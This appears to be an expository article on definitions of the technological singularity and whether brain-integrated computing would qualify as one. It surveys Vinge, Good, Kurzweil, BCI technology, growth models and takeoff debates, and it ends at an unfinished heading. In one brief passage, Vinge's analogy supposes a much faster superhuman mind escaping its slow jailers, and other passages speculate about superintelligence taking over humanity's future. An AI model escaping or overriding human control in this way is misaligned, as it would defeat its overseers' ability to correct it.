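# Definitions of the technological singularity and whether computing joined to the brain would qualify

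## What brain-integrated computing is and where the word singularity came from

The technological singularity is a supposed transition after which technology and human affairs no longer follow their earlier pattern. Most discussion of it concerns a computer, separate from people, that becomes more intelligent than its makers and then builds something more intelligent still. In a less familiar version, the computer is joined to a human brain. Brain-integrated computing exchanges signals directly with the brain and takes part in what the person perceives, thinks or does. Surgeons have already implanted simple forms of it in people with paralysis, and writers have imagined much more powerful forms for everyone else.

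Whether joining computers to people's brains would be the singularity, a step towards it or something else depends partly on what "singularity" means. Different writers have used the word for runaway growth, minds greater than human, a limit on prediction, a new level of organisation and a merger of people with machines. The answer also depends on how much the computer does, which could range from typing for a man who cannot speak to doing half his thinking.

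### The word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an equation's value approaches infinity and the equation stops giving useful results. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that physicists' models place one at the centre of a black hole. Histories of the word's use for a point in human affairs usually start with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend John von Neumann, a founder of computing who had died the year before Ulam wrote it.

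Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalls his friend's worry that civilisation might one day lose interest in abstract science. He then describes, in a single sentence, a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam writes that these made it look as though "some essential singularity" in human history lay ahead, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines or brains. Ulam puts quotation marks around the worry about science but not around the remark about the singularity, so the phrasing may well be Ulam's own. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, is less careful and prints the words as von Neumann's.

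The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. Danaylov notes that Good never called it a singularity.

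Good also thought that, until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from men and machines in a very close relationship. Others called this relationship "symbiotic", but Good preferred "biomechanical". In his modest examples, a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper", a phrase he took from his colleague M. H. A. Newman, and a chess player might supply the imagination and leave the routine calculation to the machine.

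Vernor Vinge, a novelist who also taught mathematics, put the word and the idea together. In a 2001 interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, Vinge recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He then published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's list of his own nonfiction, describes the piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". This mattered to Vinge as a writer because nobody could write a believable story set beyond a point they couldn't see past.

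Vinge (1993) made the longer statement ten years later in *Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arrive. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, biologists might improve the natural human intellect, or interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent. He called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification (IA), which means using tools to raise human intelligence rather than building a separate artificial mind. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

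Vinge, who gave the singularity its name, counted humans joined to computers among its possible causes from early on. He also distinguished his meaning from von Neumann's older one, writing that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", whereas "for me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". In the 2001 interview he granted that the two notions overlap, since both end in a situation that nobody can know in advance. On the von Neumann reading, any kind of technology could bring the change if it advanced far enough, while Vinge's requires that something smarter than a human exist first.

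### How a brain-computer interface works

The 1993 essay described direct links between brains and computers as a longtime dream of science fiction on which a few people had begun concrete work. In 1964, Grey Walter had let a surgical patient change the slides on a screen using electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain's surface that controls movement. *Brain–Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Rehabilitation* (Cantillo-Negrete, Rodríguez-García and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as the earliest system of its kind.

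A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Reading starts with a sensor. Nerve cells, or neurons, signal each other with brief electrical pulses, and large groups of them also produce slower swings in voltage. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how an electrode close enough to the cells can pick up both.

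The devices differ mainly in how close their electrodes get to the brain's neurons. Surgeons can implant electrodes by pushing needle-shaped ones into the cortex, laying a flexible sheet of them on its surface, or threading them into a blood vessel on a stent, a small mesh tube. Non-invasive devices stay outside the skull. The most common method is electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp record the summed activity of millions of neurons. Other sensors track the brain's magnetic fields or the oxygen in its blood.

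An implant picks up a stronger and more detailed signal than a scalp electrode, but it requires surgery. Because metal is much stiffer than brain tissue, every small movement rubs one against the other. Inflammation and scarring follow, and Lee and colleagues explain that these gradually degrade the signal. A scalp electrode carries no surgical risk, but its signal is blurred. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, implants are used mainly for research and for restoring movement to paralysed patients, which may keep them from healthy users in the near term.

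Because it is difficult to fit electrodes into a finished brain, Vinge proposed putting them in place while the brain was still forming, and trying this on animal embryos. Lee and colleagues describe a similar experiment. Researchers laid a mesh of electrodes, less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, on an embryo's neural plate, the flat layer of cells from which the brain grows. The plate folded up and carried the mesh inside. The researchers could then record from single neurons as the brain developed, but the mesh gave the animal no new abilities.

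Software processes the signal from the sensor, first filtering out noise, such as the electrical activity of a twitching face muscle. It then extracts features, the few measurable properties of the signal that vary with what the user intends, such as how fast certain neurons fire or how strong a certain rhythm is. A decoder turns the features into words, movements or commands, and a device carries them out. The user sees or feels the result and adjusts. Wolpaw, in *Brain computer interfaces*, points out that this feedback can change the user's intention and therefore the signals being decoded, so the person and the device adapt to each other in real time.

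Cantillo-Negrete and colleagues describe a simple example from rehabilitation. A patient imagines moving a hand while scalp electrodes record brain activity. Software cuts the recording into one-second pieces and measures the strength of each piece's alpha rhythm, a brain wave of about ten cycles a second. A decoder that engineers trained beforehand sorts each piece into "imagining the movement" or "not imagining it". When it detects imagined movement, a motorised brace moves the patient's fingers.

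The same review excludes neurofeedback and fixed-programme stimulation from the term BCI. In neurofeedback, the patient watches a measurement, such as a bar on a screen that rises and falls with the alpha rhythm, but no decoder works out what he wants. A fixed-programme stimulator delivers current regardless of what the brain is doing.

To write to the brain, a computer turns information into a pattern of small electrical pulses, and electrodes deliver them to the tissue, making neurons there more or less active. Doctors have long done a crude version of this in deep brain stimulation, a treatment for movement disorders. Pulses in the parts of the brain that handle touch or sight can produce a sensation. Specialists were slow to count any of this as part of a brain-computer interface (BCI). Wolpaw's definition covers only systems that measure activity in the nervous system and convert it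 into artificial output. The BCI Society, a professional body, has since adopted a definition that still requires measurement but also allows the system to stimulate the brain to give it useful inputs.

### Bits and information rate

Comparing such devices with one another, or with an ordinary keyboard, requires a measure of how much information they transmit. The usual unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely letters takes three such answers, so it conveys three bits. In general, learning that something is true conveys −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability assigned to it beforehand. Good used this formula in the 1965 paper. An expected message therefore carries little information, and Good mentions a sales trick that relies on this, in which the seller tells the audience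 in advance what a speech synthesiser will say so that they find it easy to understand.

The information rate of a channel is the number of bits it carries per second after accounting for errors. Suppose a user makes one yes-or-no choice every second. If the decoder is always right, the rate is one bit per second. If it is wrong a tenth of the time, at random, the rate falls to about 0.53, because the receiver cannot tell which answers are wrong. If it is wrong half the time, the rate is zero, because its output is no better than a coin toss. An implant may record a large amount of raw voltage data every second and still convey little of what the person meant.

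### Five levels of integration

"Joining a computer to the brain" covers very different arrangements. The five levels below run from least to most machine involvement in a person's mental life. A person would not have to pass through them in order.

A *read-out implant* carries signals from the brain to a computer. Casey Harrell has one. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and his speech is very hard to understand. In 2023 a surgeon at the University of California, Davis, placed four small arrays with a total of 256 electrodes in a region of Harrell's brain that coordinates speech, according to the university's release, *Brain-computer interface enables independent communication for man with ALS*. When Harrell tries to talk, the electrodes pick up activity in that region and a decoder turns it into text. He can also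 move a cursor, and UC Davis Health (2026) reports that text and cursor control together give him full use of a personal computer. He uses the system at home. Researchers at the same university have since turned brain signals directly into an audible voice, and a trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS was able to produce a musical scale, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026). Read-out implants are still used mostly in clinical trials.

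With a *two-way implant*, the computer also sends back something the person can feel, see or hear. The standard example is a robotic arm with sensors in its fingers. When the fingers touch a cup, the implant stimulates the touch area of the cortex and the user feels the contact. People have received such devices only in experiments. A headline on the Chinese news site ScienceNet reports a two-way interface that restored both walking and sensation to a patient. Artificial sight is less advanced at Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, whose *Clinical Trials* page lists active human trials for controlling devices and for speech, but only an "upcoming trial" for vision. The vision implant's first recipient was a blind cat named Kaya. The RNS System, an approved epilepsy implant that BCI Intel describes, monitors the brain and delivers a pulse when a seizure begins, but it isn't a two-way implant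 in this sense because it gives the patient no new sensation.

A *cognitive implant* would add memory or reasoning. A traveller with one might think of a Hungarian word she had never learned, as though she were remembering it. This level is hypothetical. The closest work is medical, and it exercises or repairs faculties the patient already has. Cantillo-Negrete and colleagues found 17 studies in which patients used a BCI for cognitive training, for instance after a stroke, and all the systems read the brain from outside the skull. Other researchers have stimulated the brains of people with epilepsy to try to strengthen their recall. Neither approach lets patients draw on knowledge stored in a computer or reasoning done by one.

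*Linked brains* would exchange signals with each other through computers. Two engineers, for example, might each see the part of a bridge that the other was picturing. Experimenters have passed very simple signals from one person's brain to another's with equipment outside the skull, but shared thinking like the engineers' is hypothetical. In 1993 Vinge suggested a related but less radical idea, which was to treat a team on a local computer network, working with screens and keyboards, as a "combination organism".

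At the last level, the *mostly-machine mind*, computers would do most of a person's thinking. An example would be a woman whose surgeons had gradually replaced all but a small part of her brain with electronics over many years. The limiting case is uploading, the transfer of a whole mind onto a computer. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) asks whether an uploaded human could be conscious and would still be the same person. Uploading would probably require brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. Nobody has simulated a whole person, though Good had earlier estimated that a hundred billion dollars' worth of artificial neurons, at ten dollars each, might be enough.

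## How the singularity is defined and what each definition requires

In February 2025 Elon Musk compared the singularity to a black hole, saying that humanity was on its event horizon, or point of no return. Four months later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports both remarks. Altman has since said that the singularity has arrived. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) reports that two South African experts agree on how to test that claim but disagree on whether it is true.

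Writers rarely agree on what would count as a technological singularity. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, they have used the word inconsistently, and people who work on making AI systems pursue the right goals no longer use it much. An announcement that the singularity has begun doesn't establish that it has. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses "social singularity" to describe what happens when a society acts as if the technological one were already under way or inevitable. Investors and legislators can act this way whether or not any machine has crossed any threshold.

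### Nine meanings and six families

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings from the literature. Four concern growth: technology accelerates; progress in some field becomes infinite in a finite time; growth follows an S-shaped curve, with the singularity at its steepest point; or rising complexity brings bigger payoffs and less stability until a crisis ends the pattern. Two concern feedback, in which better technology speeds up the development of technology, or smarter systems make themselves smarter still. The other three are the appearance of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and a phase transition to a new form of organisation.

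These nine meanings fall into five families: accelerating growth, the self-improvement loop, the arrival of superintelligence, the limit on prediction, and a new level of organisation. Sandberg's list does not include a sixth family, in which people merge with machines or can no longer live without them. The best-known statement of this sixth view is in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

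*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats many of the definitions as compatible, with each stressing a different aspect of similar phenomena. This is true of their mild versions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the debate into three schools in an essay first published on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), and gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

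- *Accelerating Change.* The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, from which one can date future inventions fairly precisely.
- *Event Horizon.* The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable.
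- *Intelligence Explosion.* The core claim is that minds smarter than any human could use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. The strong claim is that this process would run away and produce superintelligence before it hit physical limits.

The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky points out that the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. Making any forecast about that period contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim. Assuming that the old pace continues also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, under which progress would speed up enormously once the researchers were electronic. Nobody can consistently hold all three strong claims, and evidence for one may count against another.

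### Accelerating growth

Whether growth is accelerating depends on the measure used. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, distinguishes absolute growth, the amount a quantity gains in a period, from relative growth, the percentage it gains. If a quantity rises from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4, its growth is accelerating in absolute terms but steady in relative terms. An economy that grows by 2 per cent every year also adds more each year than the year before, so if absolute acceleration were enough, the singularity would have been under way for generations. A useful test therefore requires the percentage to keep rising.

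Sandberg discusses an equation that separates the main possibilities:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the quantity, such as knowledge, and X′ is how much it grows per year. The constant g sets the basic pace, and the exponent φ (phi) sets how much the existing stock of X helps produce more. If φ is 1, doubling X doubles the yearly gain. If φ is 0.5, doubling X raises the yearly gain by only about 41 per cent, as might happen if researchers made the easy discoveries first. If φ is 2, doubling X quadruples the yearly gain.

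If X starts at 1 and g is 0.05 per year, X initially grows at 5 per cent a year for every value of φ. After t years, X equals e^(0.05t) if φ = 1, and [1 + (1 − φ) × 0.05t]^(1/(1 − φ)) otherwise.

| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | diverges |

With φ = 0.5, the percentage growth rate falls as X rises. With φ = 1, it stays at 5 per cent, which is ordinary exponential growth. With φ = 2, it rises without limit, and X reaches infinity in year 20. This happens because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. X takes ten years to go from 1 to 2, five years from 2 to 4, and two and a half from 4 to 8. Since 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to 20, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. The curve is a hyperbola.

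Any φ above 1 eventually takes X to infinity in a finite time, which exponential growth never does, but the difference can take a long time to show. With φ = 1.1, X is 2.87 after twenty years, compared with 2.72 for the exponential. Measurement error could easily hide that gap, even though the curve with φ = 1.1 reaches infinity in year 200.

The infinity is a sign that the equation has stopped describing its subject. World population is the best example. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which, as Thorstad recounts, continued hyperbolic growth would have made the population infinite by 2026. The curve was of the φ = 2 type and had fitted the historical record well, but the infinity correctly implied that this pattern could not last. Sandberg notes that population stopped following the curve around 1970, and now, near the end of 2026, it is a little more than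 eight billion.

Such failures occur because equations like Sandberg's include the feedback that drives growth but omit resistance that is negligible at first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) adds this resistance to the exponential case by changing X′ = kX to X′ = kX − kX²/K, where k is the growth rate and K is a ceiling. The extra term removes 1 per cent of the growth when X is a hundredth of K, and all of it when X reaches K. Growth that follows a diverging curve can also have a ceiling, and the curve may describe that growth for a long time before the ceiling matters. Sandberg quotes an analysis by the physicist Didier Sornette and a colleague in which mathematical singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The date at which a model diverges is therefore best read as a date by which growth must have stopped following the model.

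An infinity can also come from the choice of metric. Ord's example is a system's average running time between failures. That time goes to infinity as the system's reliability approaches 100 per cent, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes at one kind of task.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter defines a singularity strictly, as an infinite change in an observable quantity in finite time. He distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rapidly rises far beyond the human level, from an intelligence singularity, in which it becomes infinite. He thinks the laws of physics will probably rule out the strict version. Chalmers also describes a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence both go to infinity, but doesn't adopt it. If physics does rule out a strict singularity, no technology could qualify, so the strict definition would be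 of little use for comparing technologies.

Economists have tried to work out what a singularity would look like short of infinite growth. William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, considers the idea that information technology might cross a boundary after which economic growth rises sharply. Cheap computing isn't enough by itself, because production also needs labour, energy and materials, and people need goods such as food as well as electronic output. The result depends on how easily information can replace these other inputs. If it replaces them easily, growth speeds up; otherwise the scarce inputs hold growth back, and even large improvements in computing eventually stop mattering to the economy as a whole.

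Nordhaus devised tests, which anyone could rerun, of whether an economy is approaching the singularity. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the paper, lists two of the expected indications, accelerating productivity growth and capital's share of income approaching 100 per cent. Nordhaus found that productivity growth was slowing. *Failed Singularity Model* reports that four of his six predictions had the wrong sign. These results describe the American economy up to about 2016 and are little evidence about the present one, but the tests are still valid.

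One of Nordhaus's simulations also shows that growth can accelerate without self-improvement or a superhuman mind. He held the amount of labour constant and let technology make capital 10 per cent more productive every year. Growth accelerated even though innovation didn't, because the economy relied more and more on its fastest-improving input. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), output becomes unbounded in finite time by a different route, which doesn't require a superhuman mind either. Accumulating data or capital alone gives only finite growth, but in the model more of each leads to more of the other.

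### The self-improvement loop

The core sense of "singularity", as Chalmers calls it, comes from I. J. Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. In this sense, a singularity is an intelligence explosion produced by repeated self-improvement. It does not require anything to become infinite or thinking to get faster.

People have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and engineers design computer chips on computers, so a test based on a self-improvement loop has to say how strong the loop must be. Yudkowsky supplies a threshold by comparing the loop to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *k* further improvements of similar size. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. In general, the total is 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1, so a *k* of 0.9 gives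 a total of ten. When *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and above 1 each round is larger than the last. Two research programmes with *k* at 0.9 and 1.1 might look alike in their first few rounds.

Both the size of each gain and the time each round takes matter. Toby Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time. A 1985 model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff shows why it is important. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and then take over the research that produces the doublings. After the first doubling, which takes two years, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and the times keep halving, so the whole infinite series takes four years.

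If some step in the process can't take less than a month, only a finite number of rounds fits into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the individual gains are. Ord proves that a self-improvement loop diverges only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, and the gains together exceed every limit. The gains don't have to increase, and can even shrink slowly. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, since some of the relevant loops, such as developing a new way to manufacture chips, take decades.

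Growth can be extreme even if it never becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord points out that if a measure of capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, it would grow faster than any exponential but would not reach a singularity in the mathematical sense. Many readers would mistake this growth for a hyperbola. A steady tenfold speed-up of research would not change the shape of the curve, but it would still deliver a decade of progress every year.

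Thorstad states the singularity hypothesis in a more demanding form, partly because he means to argue against it. It has three parts: artificial agents improve their own general intelligence; that intelligence grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period; and the growth continues until it causes a fundamental discontinuity in human history, after which agents far more intelligent than people determine humanity's future. A self-improvement loop that made research ten times faster for five years and then stalled for lack of new ideas would satisfy the first part but not the third.

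Thorstad's figures show how fast intelligence must grow to count as an explosion. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2 per cent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

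Vinge was one of the few writers to describe what a failed singularity would look like. If engineers could not automate the design work needed to improve computers further, hardware performance would level off, leaving people with some very powerful machines that they could not improve. He thought this might look like a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

A test for a self-improvement loop has to separate the loop's effect from everything else that speeds up research. If a laboratory's staff and budget double every year, that growth alone may explain why its products improve faster each year. Better evidence would be successive generations that bring equal or larger gains in less time while outside resources stay roughly constant.

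### The arrival of superintelligence

The third definition is a threshold, so it doesn't matter how anyone reaches it. Sandberg illustrates this with what he calls linear takeover, in which machines overtake humans without progress accelerating or any machine improving itself. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year from a very low start. For a long time observers barely notice, because they are bad at telling apart two levels of intelligence that are both far below their own. Then the machines cross the narrow range of human intelligence and seem to have leapt ahead.

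Chalmers defines two thresholds for artificial minds. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He judges intelligence by what a system does, which avoids the question of whether it is conscious.

The comparison with the mouse doesn't quantify superintelligence. Some advocates of the singularity hypothesis require a mind a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as a person, but Ord explains that such multiples mean little until somebody picks a scale. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a given opponent. Neither scale is the true one, and there are no agreed scales for general intelligence. A safer test for superintelligence is which tasks a mind can do and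 how decisively it beats the best people at them.

Vinge also distinguished minds that think faster than people from minds of a different kind. He called fast thinking *weak superhumanity*. His example is a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Two minutes for the jailers would give him almost four years to plan, and Vinge had little doubt that he would escape.

*Strong superhumanity* is more than a human mind running at high speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. Presumably it would not, because the dog lacks something that extra time can't supply. By analogy, a strongly superhuman mind might understand things that no human would work out in a million years. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say exactly what such a mind would be like, but he expected it to communicate far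 faster than speech or writing allows when it needed to, to copy and merge parts of itself, and to expand or contract its self-awareness to suit the problem.

Vinge counted fast thinking as a form of superintelligence. Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are independent, so greater speed alone doesn't make a mind more intelligent. A perfect copy of an average engineer running a million times faster would therefore pass the weak form of Vinge's test but fail Chalmers's.

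Nordhaus defines superintelligence in economic terms, which brings it closer to something observable. He places the singularity at the point where humans no longer make any difference to economic performance. A smaller-scale test would be whether adding the best human experts to a machine's work still improves the result.

### The limit on prediction

Vinge also described the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded". Chalmers's loose sense of the word is similar. It refers to ever-faster technological change that leads to consequences nobody can predict.

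Yudkowsky sets out the argument for the strongest version, which he attributes to Vinge. The argument is that predicting the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would require playing at its level, so predicting what a superhuman mind would do would require being at least as intelligent. This conclusion is broader than the example supports. Someone who could not have predicted Deep Blue's moves could still have predicted that it would beat him. Similarly, a person may be able to predict what another mind will achieve without knowing how, provided he knows its goal.

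Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Hutter distinguishes insiders, software minds living through the change, from outsiders, ordinary people watching it. Insiders might notice nothing if everything in their world sped up equally, but outsiders would soon lose track of it. Outsiders might not even recognise intelligence in what they saw, because information with all its redundancy removed looks like random noise. Kurzweil uses the metaphor of a singularity because people can't comprehend so radical a shift with their present intelligence, but he expects them to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt, so the limit of what they can understand would keep moving further away.

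Ordinary complexity can also make forecasting fail. Sandberg describes a market model by the researcher Hamacher in which price and quantity keep adjusting to each other. For some settings, prices become chaotic and a tiny error in the starting figures grows until forecasts are worthless, even though nobody in the model is superhuman. Financial crises, wars and epidemics have also surprised most experts, but they aren't called singularities. A failure of prediction counts as a singularity only if it is widespread, lasting and caused by the technology in question.

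### A new level of organisation

When single cells formed bodies, they became parts of a larger system with its own level of control. Theorists call such a change a metasystem transition, and some expect people and their machines to go through one. A metasystem transition changes how the parts relate to the whole, so it could happen without any individual becoming more intelligent.

As Sandberg observes, this definition is largely qualitative, and the transition remains undefined until somebody specifies the parts and how they interact. We can still test for three signs seen in the biological cases: the parts specialise, they come to depend on the whole, and something begins to coordinate them.

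A broader definition counts any radical change in how a society is organised as a singularity. Sandberg reviews work by the economist Robin Hanson, who found that the human economy over the last two million years fits a sequence of three growth modes. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each transition was quick compared with what came before it. If such transitions count, humanity has already been through at least two singularities, so another would be remarkable but not unique.

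### Merger and inseparability

Kurzweil predicts that people will extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. "This event is what I mean by the Singularity," he writes, and he expects it around 2045. He stresses that the word is a metaphor and that rates of change won't become infinite. In his 2005 book, which Smith quotes in a blog post for The Times of Israel, he predicted that intelligence would expand "by a factor of trillions".

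A 2023 article in The Conversation defines the singularity without numbers. It starts with AI that reaches human-level abilities and irreversibly changes civilisation, then describes the singularity as "the dawn of our inseparability from machines", after which people could not live without machines and still function as human beings. It presents brain implants as arguably the first stage.

If "singularity" means a merger of people with machines, then joining computers to people's brains is a singularity by definition, or becomes one once the joining goes far enough. But someone who asks whether brain-integrated computing would bring a singularity wants to know whether it would break the earlier pattern of technology and human affairs, and this definition gives no reason to think it would. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about defining the singularity as the moment when technology develops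 fastest. Such a definition comes with no argument, and nothing follows from meeting it.

Inseparability is also too easy a condition to meet. Most city dwellers would die within weeks if the machines that pump their water and move their food stopped working. They have depended on these machines for a long time without brain implants.

Kurzweil's definition of the singularity includes two predictions besides the merging of humans and computers. He predicts an enormous increase in intelligence, which can be tested as a claim about superintelligence. He also predicts a change too radical for people today to comprehend, which is a claim about the limits of prediction. Both predictions could turn out false even if every adult had a computer in their brain.

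### Local or global, fast or slow

Sandberg adds two distinctions that apply to all the families. A singularity may be local, as when one system or small group suddenly becomes far more capable, or global, as when the whole economy changes. It may also be fast or slow, ranging from the speed at which computers run to the usual pace of historical change.

People who agree on the definition often disagree about how quickly the change would happen. In a well-known debate that AISafety.info describes, Yudkowsky argued for a sudden, local change driven by a system that improves itself, and Hanson for a more gradual one spread across many systems. Both expected very rapid change eventually. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has predicted what he calls a slow takeoff, which still leads to hyperbolic growth. Bostrom's "fast" takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, while Chalmers says only that superintelligence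 would follow within decades of the first AI more intelligent than any human.

A superintelligent system in a sealed laboratory would satisfy the definition by threshold on its first day, but life outside would continue as before. Human affairs would leave their earlier pattern only if the system's effects spread. Anyone who uses the tests below should therefore also say how much of the world has to change, and how quickly.

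| Family | Test | Observation that would show the test met |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating growth | The percentage growth rate of a stated quantity keeps rising. | World output doubles several times in a row, and each doubling takes clearly less time than the one before. |
| Self-improvement loop | Each improvement leads to at least one more of similar size. | With staff, money and equipment roughly constant, successive generations of minds or tools bring equal or larger gains in less time. Progress slows when researchers go back to an older generation. |
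| Arrival of superintelligence | A mind greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. | It beats leading experts by a wide margin at nearly every kind of intellectual task, and their help no longer improves its work. |
| Limit on prediction | The technology makes human affairs unpredictable to people who don't have it. | Forecasters with good records do no better than chance across most subjects, year after year, and can trace their failures to the technology. |
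| New level of organisation | Separate people or systems become parts of a larger one with its own level of control. | The members specialise, the larger system coordinates what they do, and they can no longer function when they leave it. |
| Merger or inseparability | People join with machines or cannot function without them. | People think partly with machines, or stop functioning when the machines do. Brain-integrated computing can meet this test by definition. |

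## The view that computing joined to the brain would bring a singularity

Vernor Vinge thought that people might reach superhuman intelligence by connecting themselves closely to computers, and that a singularity would follow. Ray Kurzweil still predicts something similar. Elon Musk and the founders of Merge Labs, a company working on brain-computer interfaces, want to build the same connection for a somewhat different reason. They expect AI to become extremely capable, and they want people to be able to keep up with it or use it well.

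### Vinge's case for intelligence amplification

In 1993, Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely an easier way to create superhuman minds than AI, the approach people usually imagine. IA starts with a human mind, in which evolution has already produced working perception, language and common sense. AI researchers would have to work out what makes people intelligent and then build all of it into a machine.

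Vinge also mentioned the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis's argument that partnerships between organisms drive much of evolution. A new kind of mind might likewise grow out of an older one.

This argument was stronger in 1993 than it is now. Its premise is that engineers must understand human intelligence before they can build an artificial version, but they have since produced very capable AI by training programs on huge quantities of text. Those programs work quite differently from a brain. Starting with a person may still be a good way to get a superhuman mind, but it no longer looks like an obvious shortcut.

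Most of the projects Vinge proposed required no surgery. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, to find out whether a person could improve the play of a program that already beat almost everyone. For problems in which a computer searches a vast range of possible solutions, he wanted displays that would let people use their intuition to guide the search. He thought software that advised managers should also take guidance from them. He also suggested closer collaboration between artists and computers, and interfaces that would free people from their desks. He thought the internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list. In 1993, he wrote that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

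Vinge's proposals for connecting computers to the nervous system began with artificial limbs, which could use links between nerves and silicon. A slow link directly into the brain also seemed feasible, because people learn so flexibly that the electrodes might not need to reach exactly the right neurons. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require knowing the fine structure of the visual system and placing an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast new path to those the brain already has would be far harder, so Vinge turned to experiments on developing embryos. By his account, the links most likely to make someone superhuman would be harder to build than those that would mainly help patients.

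Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, argued that another reason to pursue IA is that it could help researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached, and so give them some control, though it might not slow the transition down. He distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. He accepted a friend's objection to IA that evolution has left people with violent instincts that a machine designed from scratch might lack. He also worried that IA would create an elite.

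### Kurzweil's larger neocortex

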